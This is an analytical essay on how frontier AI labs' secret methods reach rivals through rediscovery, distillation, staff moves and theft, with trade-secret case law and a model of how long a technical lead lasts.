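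AI models that do research could make developers less independent of one another. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. According to Zvi, both findings date from 16 October and give roughly the same running time, exp(O(n/√log n)) for a problem of size n, which is only slightly better than exponential. The two companies' models may have found similar proofs because they had learned from much the same literature. If such models also suggest training methods, their owners could start making the same discoveries in the same week. The case is only suggestive, because everyone in the field already knew this problem was worth solving, whereas there is no published list of training methods waiting to be found.

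Rediscovery is also harder for a developer with few chips, because testing ideas takes compute. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek is a partial exception, since it invented Group Relative Policy Optimization and a form of attention that needs less memory. But it published both, so developers with far more chips could use them too.

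### Learning from a rival's success

Reasoning models are a well-documented recent example of a breakthrough that rivals quickly followed. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through problems at length, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to answer. OpenAI published a few examples of the model's reasoning but hid the rest from users, partly for competitive reasons. Rivals therefore knew roughly what to aim for but had to work out for themselves what to reward in training.

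| Date | Reasoning model | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 10 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 19 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI's Grok 3 | 23 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 |

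DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a simple method in which the company gave its base model mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and was rewarded for the correct ones. This alone raised its score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible solutions, but neither worked well. Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5, released the same day, also described reinforcement learning that used neither technique. Both companies knew from OpenAI's success that a working method existed, but they had to discover for themselves that these more complicated techniques were unnecessary.

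DeepSeek probably did this with much less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 about ten times as much. It calls the o1 estimate speculative because that estimate assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

Release dates are a poor guide to when a rival understood the method. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement in September 2024, but Anthropic did not release one until 24 weeks after the announcement. Rivals may also have started before the announcement, since Reuters had reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out after DeepSeek had published its recipe, so they are weaker evidence that a demonstration alone is enough for rivals to reproduce a method.

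R1 would be weaker evidence too if DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI suggested in January 2025. *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, and DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which would have included some AI-generated text. The denial is plausible because OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, and DeepSeek's own method could produce similar reasoning without access to o1's.

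An earlier case better shows how much another team can do with only an outline of a method. At the end of November 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a protein, at the CASP14 competition. Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues, a team led from the University of Washington, then built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare related protein sequences, that it predicted the shape directly from them, and that its last part gave consistent results however the protein was rotated. The team did not know the detailed architecture, the errors AlphaFold 2 was trained to minimise or DeepMind's training techniques.

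RoseTTAFold came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. On a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match the real ones, it scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, so it was about twice as far from a perfect score. Epoch AI read these figures off a chart. It estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. But RoseTTAFold's chips had special circuits for matrix arithmetic that were about four times as fast as their ordinary ones, and if the team relied on those, RoseTTAFold may have used more compute than AlphaFold 2. OpenFold, a later academic project, matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but only after DeepMind had published its paper and code.

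The case also favoured imitation because Baker's group was already among the best in the field, the training data were mostly public, and the competition provided an agreed test. A company trying to match a rival's language model also has to guess what data the rival trained it on.

Epoch AI doubts that imitation of this kind could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If efficiency across the field improves tenfold a year, the leaders become about 1.8 times more efficient in that time. Imitators also have to pay for experiments to find out which details work. Leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish as much as DeepSeek does.

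### What distillation passes on

Distillation lets a developer copy what a model can do without working out how its owner made it. In its original form, it trains a student model on all the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible next tokens. If the teacher gives token x a probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training reduces

−Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A developer distilling its own model can train the student on all three numbers. Outsiders using a rival's product usually see only the word the model chose, so they can only train the student to make that word more likely, by reducing −ln q(x). With enough text this teaches the student much the same thing, but each word carries less information.

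Text alone can still be very effective. DeepSeek had R1 and other DeepSeek models write 800,000 examples and used them to train smaller open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to only about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
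| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student acquired most of R1's ability on MATH but little of it on the harder tests. On GPQA, one of the harder tests, guessing would score 25% because each question has four options. Someone who tested the students only on MATH would conclude that distillation had passed on almost all of R1's ability.

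DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning alone. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. For a small model, training on a stronger model's outputs worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. But someone had to train the stronger model first, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

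Epoch AI thinks distillation could plausibly make a developer several times as compute-efficient across a broad range of tasks, though it calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3 did better than the best other open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's small models, which are probably distilled, provide similar evidence. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. If distillation made a follower four times as efficient, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to 2.5-fold.

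A distilled student also learns only from what the teacher's outputs contain, so it gains little or nothing in areas the follower never thinks to ask about. The outputs do not include the teacher's architecture, its data mixture or the software that kept its training run going. They also lack the tasks and rewards the teacher's owner used for reinforcement learning, which the follower still has to build to keep improving the student.

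The teacher's hidden reasoning may be the most useful thing a product leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment to measure its value, in which OpenAI trained two versions of one pretrained model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it was ahead only when both versions could use the most compute tested, and the other did better with less.

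OpenAI took this as support for hiding its models' reasoning. The support is fairly weak, because a rival that can do its own reinforcement learning seems to recover much of the difference. The advantage at the highest compute matters more if the rival wants a model for very difficult tasks, where models reason longest.

### Accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's outputs. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks,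 where Anthropic considered Claude most distinctive. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, in addition to the text that Claude provides to copy. It also says that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

Judging by these numbers, some labs got far more help than others. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, over 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks that much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek would have collected only about 1.5 billion tokens, too few to explain much of its progress unless it also collected data from other companies' models.

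Anthropic nevertheless claims that all three companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and its claim helps explain why Chinese models have improved despite those restrictions. Its evidence is stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, and it published counts but not the account records behind them. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

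In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to calling what these companies did "distillation". He argues that distillation is standard in post-training, and that getting around limits on access should be called jailbreaking or abuse. As late as October 2024, OpenAI was encouraging developers to distil its leading models through its own service, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. This matters for judging a lead because a model trained on a rival's outputs is not necessarily the product of misconduct, and leading developers also use distillation, at least with their own models.

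Anthropic later made a larger accusation against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million conversations. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra for their newest models. DeepSeek's model came out on 17 October, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, about six weeks after OpenAI released Astra. If The Information's report is right, DeepSeek released a model distilled from Astra in less time than any rival took to release an answer to o1, which was at least ten weeks. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and IBTimes UK points out that nobody has published technical records that would confirm it.

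Fraud connected with distillation also affected people outside the laboratories that month. Zvi's newsletter listed a case of massive fraudulent distillation together with a flaw, since fixed, in OpenAI's API. Separately, attackers breached OpenCode, a coding tool that connects to several companies' models. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that customers found charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack. When other people pay for the outputs, outsiders can learn even less from a developer's spending about what went into its model.

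Laboratories have become better at preventing distillation. Anthropic said that early evidence showed distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data from Claude. OpenAI said that automated attempts to recover a model's reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against the original GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These are the companies' own measurements. Sources told reporters that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, so one company's defences may do little while a comparable model is easier to copy.

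### Methods that resist copying

Rivals most easily notice methods that visibly change what a model does. Anyone who used o1 could see that it took longer to answer and did better on hard problems. A method that only makes training cheaper is much harder to notice. If a laboratory learned to train the same model with half the compute, the model's outputs would be unchanged, so rivals would get no hint that the method existed, and a student model trained on those outputs would not learn it. Rivals might still rediscover the method, since every developer wants cheaper training.

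A better data mixture is more exposed because it improves the model's answers. But many other changes could have caused the same improvement, and a rival cannot tell from the answers which documents the developer kept. Through distillation, the rival can gain some of the benefit in the areas it asks about. To get the rest, it would have to run its own experiments, which might lead to a different mixture that works just as well.

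Methods that help only at great scale are the hardest for a small developer to rediscover, because its own tests would show no benefit. Learning that such a method works for someone else might persuade the developer to keep trying, but it would still need enough chips to use the method. Large rivals can rediscover these methods more easily. Such secrets therefore mostly separate developers that already differ in compute, so ranking developers by how many chips they have will at least put them in the right order.

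A laboratory can make copying even harder by keeping its best model for internal use, which leaves rivals with no outputs to train on. If it publishes the model's proof of a famous theorem, rivals can read the proof and learn that such a model is possible. If it publishes nothing, they have to rediscover its methods or learn them from someone who has seen them.

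## Job moves, leaks and theft, and what the law prevents

Anyone who has worked on a secret method can take it to a rival by using what they remember in a new job, describing the method in a job interview, or copying files before they resign. American law can punish the copying, but it does much less to stop people from using what they remember, and California protects their right to leave.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

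A model's weights are a very large file. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need almost two days to send a closed model of that size out of a company's network. The company can watch for such a transfer or limit how fast data leaves. Anthropic described such a limit in May 2025, when it strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4.

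A method can be much smaller than a model's weights. DeepSeek's main finding about reasoning models fits in a sentence: a developer can reward the model for correct final answers that a program can check, without scoring each step. If DeepSeek had kept this secret, an employee could have revealed it in conversation. Other insights are long pieces of code, which a company can guard much as it guards weights. But even an employee who leaves without the code may remember which approaches failed, and this can save a rival months of experiments.

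Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but it goes out of date when the owner trains a better one. A leaked method can be applied to every later model, provided the person who learns it has the chips to use it. Leaked methods are therefore worth most to rivals with a lot of compute, and each leak to such a rival makes chip counts a better guide to who is ahead.

### What employees may take with them

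California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voids agreements that stop employees from working for a competitor, so a researcher can leave one frontier laboratory and immediately join another. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the state strengthened this ban from January 2024. Employees can now sue over such agreements, the ban covers agreements signed in other states, and employers had to tell staff that their existing non-compete clauses were void.

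A researcher's old employer can still sue over trade secrets after she leaves. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A rival breaks the law if it acquires, discloses or uses the secret when it knows, or should know, that someone obtained it improperly or had a duty to keep it confidential. A company that discovers the same method independently, or works it out by studying a product, does not violate the act. Courts cannot use the act to stop a researcher from taking a job merely because of what she knows.

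Courts separate a secret from an employee's general skill, though the line is often unclear. Mondaq's commentary cites *Hooked Media Group v. Apple*, a 2020 California case. The court held that a company cannot sue a former employee just for using her own knowledge in a new job, because that would impose a non-compete agreement on her after the fact.

A researcher who has learned to recognise the first signs of a failing training run can use that judgement at any employer. The exact proportions of her old employer's data mixture are probably a trade secret, even if she carries them only in her head. Her knowledge that a certain technique failed three times is harder to classify. Her old employer could claim it as a secret, but she can hardly forget it when she chooses her next experiment.

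The law gives companies a claim over algorithmic secrets but very little over tacit knowledge. In California, a lead that depends on individual know-how therefore has weak legal protection, and less than a lead spread across a large team.

Because California employers cannot use non-compete agreements, trade-secret suits are one of their few remaining remedies. Companies filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect. That figure counts accusations, whether or not they were proven.

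### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

One accusation directly concerns training methods. Xuechen Li joined xAI in early 2024 and was one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* reports xAI's allegations that Li sold about $7 million of its shares and copied confidential documents to a personal system on the day the money became available. He resigned three days later, on 28 July 2025, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleged that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and later admitted it orally and in a handwritten document. The company claimed the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work.

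xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused Li of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), Li's lawyer conceded at a hearing in early September that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a potential criminal case. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case proceeds, so it does not establish that Li took anything. Li later invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination when asked whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI.

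xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, accusing it of poaching staff to get at confidential information, including source code. OpenAI (2025) called the theories meritless. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

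xAI then concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while applying to OpenAI. It alleged that his slides covered Grok 4's training recipes, which of them had worked best, and what had caused problems in post-training. If that is right, the slides contained some of the most useful things a rival could learn.

Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026, and did not let xAI amend its complaint again. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she first rejected the claim that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets. OpenAI had asked him to present the technical side of a past project. xAI argued that asking this of an engineer who worked on reinforcement learning amounted to asking for xAI's methods. Lin considered such questions routine in hiring, and reasoned that if they counted as inducement, employers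 would risk liability whenever they asked about a candidate's past work.

She also found too little to suggest that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. The first slide was marked "confidential", but xAI did not allege that Li had shown the slides, and he might have used them as notes. Even if OpenAI's engineers had seen the label, they could have taken it to refer to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment process confidential, or thought that the information was sensitive but not a trade secret.

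The claim would have failed even if OpenAI had known. xAI alleged only that OpenAI received what Li presented, which could at most count as acquiring a secret. Courts interpret "acquire" as requiring active conduct, so passive receipt is not enough. Lin added that a different rule would come close to holding companies liable for merely possessing a secret.

Lin ruled only on whether xAI had alleged enough to continue. She did not decide whether Li had revealed anything or whether OpenAI had used it, and her order left xAI's separate claims against Li undecided. But under her reasoning on passive receipt, a laboratory interviewing a rival's engineers can listen to them describe past work with little legal risk, provided it does not ask for secrets or knowingly use any it hears.

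Knowing use would still be unlawful, but it may be even harder to prove than disclosure. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a post on the law firm Beck Reed Riden's blog, asks how xAI could have shown that a particular file or method had shaped one of OpenAI's models. The models' answers would rarely settle this, so xAI would have needed OpenAI's training code or internal messages, which a company can usually obtain only after its suit survives a motion to dismiss. xAI asked to pause the case for six months while it looked for evidence in other litigation, but Lin refused because a company must investigate before it sues. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay just over $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees.

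### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors had much better evidence against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another, Zhisuan. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

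The files described the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They were more about running a data centre efficiently than about how to build any one model. A rival with this knowledge could get more computation from the same number of chips.

On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In June the judge, Vince Chhabria, refused him a new trial and wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But economic espionage also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage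 convictions for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge and upheld the seven for theft of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The courts have found that Ding stole trade secrets, but prosecutors failed to prove that he did so for the Chinese government. The Justice Department's January announcement still describes both as established. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria also called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", a description that does not fit a well-run state operation.

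Ding faced up to ten years for each theft count. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than one year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the additional fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

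In one document, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's platform of 10,000 chips and claimed that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The experience of physicists who tried to build lasers from written reports gives some reason to doubt this, but Ding's project never properly tested it. His lawyers told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and Zhisuan no longer operates. The case is good evidence that an employee can take a great deal of written knowledge, but it doesn't show that a rival gained anything from it.

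The Ding case also shows how hard it is to notice that someone has copied documents. The plain text of 2,000 pages takes up several megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a large model's weights. Prosecutors said Ding also had an intern scan his identification card so that he would appear to be in the office while he was in China promoting his company.

### Apple's dispute with OpenAI

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, alleged the sort of active conduct that was missing from xAI's claims, though it concerns hardware and is little evidence of who has better training methods. According to Mondaq's commentary, Apple alleged that a former engineer, Chang Liu, kept a company laptop and used a software flaw to download confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also alleged that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, asked Apple employees to bring parts and prototypes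 to job interviews.

OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny the allegations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports that OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. They accuse Apple of learning about an unreleased device and hardware plans from an employee who had left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. Neither company has proved its claims.

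One of Apple's allegations could also apply to an AI laboratory. The Decoder's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly running a "coordinated campaign"* reports that OpenAI allegedly advised recruits not to name their new employer and not to quit immediately, so that they could keep their access to confidential data during their two weeks' notice. An employer can defend against this by cutting off access as soon as someone resigns, but that would have been too late to stop Ding, who copied his files before resigning, or Li, if xAI's account is right.

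### Defences and their costs

Before anyone leaves, a company can protect a method by telling fewer people about it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could learn about new projects. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss the model in shared offices only with colleagues who had also been admitted to the project.

Even a small chance that any one person will leak a method adds up in a large group. Suppose each person who knows the method has a 1% chance of passing it to a rival in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 99% if 500 people know it (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) and about 26% if only 30 do. The numbers are invented, but they help explain why a company might accept considerable inconvenience to keep a project small.

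But researchers who do not know about a method cannot improve it, combine it with their own or notice its flaws. Safety staff may also be unable to learn how the company trained the model they are testing. Los Alamos faced the same choice during the Second World War. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss the bomb fairly freely within the laboratory, although the army preferred to keep groups apart. This openness helped the work but also made it easier for Klaus Fuchs to spy on the project.

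Employers can also delay a departing researcher. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-compete agreements of up to a year for some staff in Britain, where courts can enforce reasonable ones. DeepMind continued to pay these staff while they waited, though it got no work in return, and the agreements may make it harder to recruit people who want to be free to leave. Much of what a researcher knows may be common knowledge by the time she starts her new job. But a method that nobody else has found by then will be just as valuable, and her judgement will probably stay useful even longer. In California, a court would probably treat a year's compulsory leave as another form of non-compete agreement.

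The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Shortly afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company had asked some staff to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and may not describe current practice.

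Although DeepSeek publishes a lot, its papers do not contain its researchers' judgement or future plans. Travel limits may help protect these, because people who cannot travel are harder for foreign companies to recruit. The limits do not stop researchers from moving between Chinese companies, so they would protect a national lead better than a company's. They also keep researchers away from foreign conferences and colleagues, and could discourage Chinese scientists abroad from coming home.

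*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues (2024), has the best-known scale for judging how secure a developer is. Its five levels are based on which attackers a company could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal groups and the company's own insiders. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 covers the most capable states' top-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

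Nevo and colleagues wrote the security levels for weights, so a company that reaches a high level may not protect its methods as well. Vetting staff and isolating networks protect code and documents as well as weights. But limiting how fast data can leave a network, or keeping weights on a few locked-down machines, does little to protect an idea that hundreds of people discuss every day, as OpenAI found when a hacker got into its internal communications in 2023.

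To protect a one-sentence idea as well as the fifth level protects weights, a laboratory would have to control whom its researchers talk to, where they travel and where they work next. Some weapons programmes have imposed such conditions. A Californian company that tried this would lose many researchers to competitors and could not legally stop them.

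## How long a secret technique keeps its owner ahead

A laboratory will probably lose most of its secrets eventually, because rivals rediscover methods, hire people who know them, or learn from a product that a method exists. By then the laboratory may have found new ones. Its lead depends on how long rivals take to get each method and how much methods improve in the meantime.

### A rule for the size of the lead

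Suppose a laboratory's methods improve its compute efficiency g-fold a year, and rivals obtain every method L months late (L is the diffusion lag). After t months the laboratory's efficiency has grown by a factor of g^(t/12). Its rivals are where it was L months earlier, at g^((t − L)/12). Dividing the first by the second gives:

owner's advantage = g^(L/12)

Estimates of g run from 1.3 to 60, and the table uses two middle values, 3 and 6. Its last two rows show the lag that would offset a rival's larger stock of chips, calculated by reversing the formula.

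| | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage if rivals are 4 months late | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| Advantage if rivals are 12 months late | 3× | 6× |
| Lag that offsets a 2.8-fold compute gap | 11 months | 7 months |
| Lag that offsets a tenfold compute gap | 25 months | 15 months |

At these rates, even a year's lead in methods does not make up for a tenfold compute gap. But at the end of 2025 the first and fifth frontier laboratories differed in compute by only 2.8-fold, which a lead in methods of 7 to 11 months would offset.

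The owner must keep inventing to stay ahead, because rivals catch up L months after it stops. The rule also tends to overstate the advantage, because some progress comes from published methods that everyone gets at once. If these account for half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, a year's lag at g = 6 gives a 2.4-fold (√6) advantage rather than a sixfold one. Rivals have secrets too, and two laboratories that are equally good at finding and keeping them have no advantage over each other, however long L is.

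Methods also spread at different speeds. Suppose half of a laboratory's progress reaches rivals in four months because they can see it in the laboratory's products, and the other half takes two years because it only makes training cheaper. The average lag is 14 months, which at g = 6 gives an advantage of about 8 times. The slow half alone accounts for a factor of 6. Estimating L from reasoning models, which rivals copied within months, could therefore badly underestimate a laboratory's lead.

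### Why the open-weight lag is a different number

Outsiders can't observe L directly, but they can measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

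Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had been released. The lag is longer on some tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models' cyber abilities and put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The lag between countries is also longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

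None of these numbers measures how long a secret technique keeps its owner ahead, because followers also have fewer chips and can train on the leaders' outputs. For example, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, slightly below the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out almost six months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi's lag reflects that difference in compute as well as any methods its developer, Moonshot, lacked.

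A simple extension of the rule separates the causes. Let R be the followers' disadvantage in compute, D the factor by which distillation improves their efficiency, and G the yearly growth in the leaders' effective compute. The measured lag in months is then:

M = 12 × ln(R × g^(L/12) / D) / ln(G)

A measured lag of four months is consistent with very different leads in methods (L), depending on how much distillation helps followers. Suppose better methods raise efficiency sixfold a year (g = 6) and everyone's compute grows fourfold a year, roughly OpenAI's pace in 2025, so that effective compute grows 24-fold (G = 24). A four-month lag then means that the leaders have 2.9 times as much effective compute. Suppose also that followers have a tenth of the leaders' compute. If distillation makes followers four times as efficient, L is only about one month. If it makes them ten times as efficient,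 L is about seven months. If it doesn't help at all, the followers' own methods must be 3.5 times as efficient as the leaders'.

The measured lag can also change while secrets spread exactly as before. In the first case, ending distillation would raise M from four months to about nine, but this increase would not mean that American laboratories had become better at keeping secrets. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the same nine-month figure in November 2026, as an upper estimate of how far Chinese models might fall behind after stricter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. The agreement is partly luck, because the inputs here are only illustrative.

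With equal chips and no distillation, rivals who get methods four months late are only 2.3 months behind in capability, because their growing compute also moves them forward. If compute stopped growing, they would be the full four months behind. Mertens and colleagues consider it uncertain that compute can keep growing at past rates, and they expect future progress to depend more on methods if it cannot. The same secrets would then put their owner further ahead.

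Epoch AI warns that its figure probably understates the gap in capability. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading laboratories hold back some of their best models. Followers hold models back too. Alibaba, for example, keeps its best models closed, so the open-weight lag does not include them.

### When a gap disappears from the scores

How large a gap looks depends on the measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, on the index Raschka used, and 28% lower on the one Tom's Hardware used. The same company produces both indexes.

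Fogelson and colleagues prove more generally that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. This holds even if the leader's compute grows faster every year, as long as followers keep benefiting from some shared progress in chips or methods. Secrets can slow the convergence but can't prevent it unless shared progress stops completely. On measures without a maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute. Few useful measures grow that slowly.

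A small difference in error rates matters more on long tasks. Suppose a leader makes a mistake on 1% of steps and a follower on 2%. (Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute.) They score 99% and 98% on single steps, but the leader has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and the follower only 34. If both cut their errors tenfold, their scores become 99.9% and 99.8%, which look almost the same, but the leader now has an even chance of completing 693 steps and the follower 346. A secret technique could therefore stop mattering to someone who wants short answers but remain decisive for someone who wants an AI to work alone for weeks.

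### The "no moat" memo

The best-known argument that secrets cannot protect a lead comes from a memo written inside Google. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer whom Fortune (2023) identified as the author, circulated it in April 2023, and it leaked the next month. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it.

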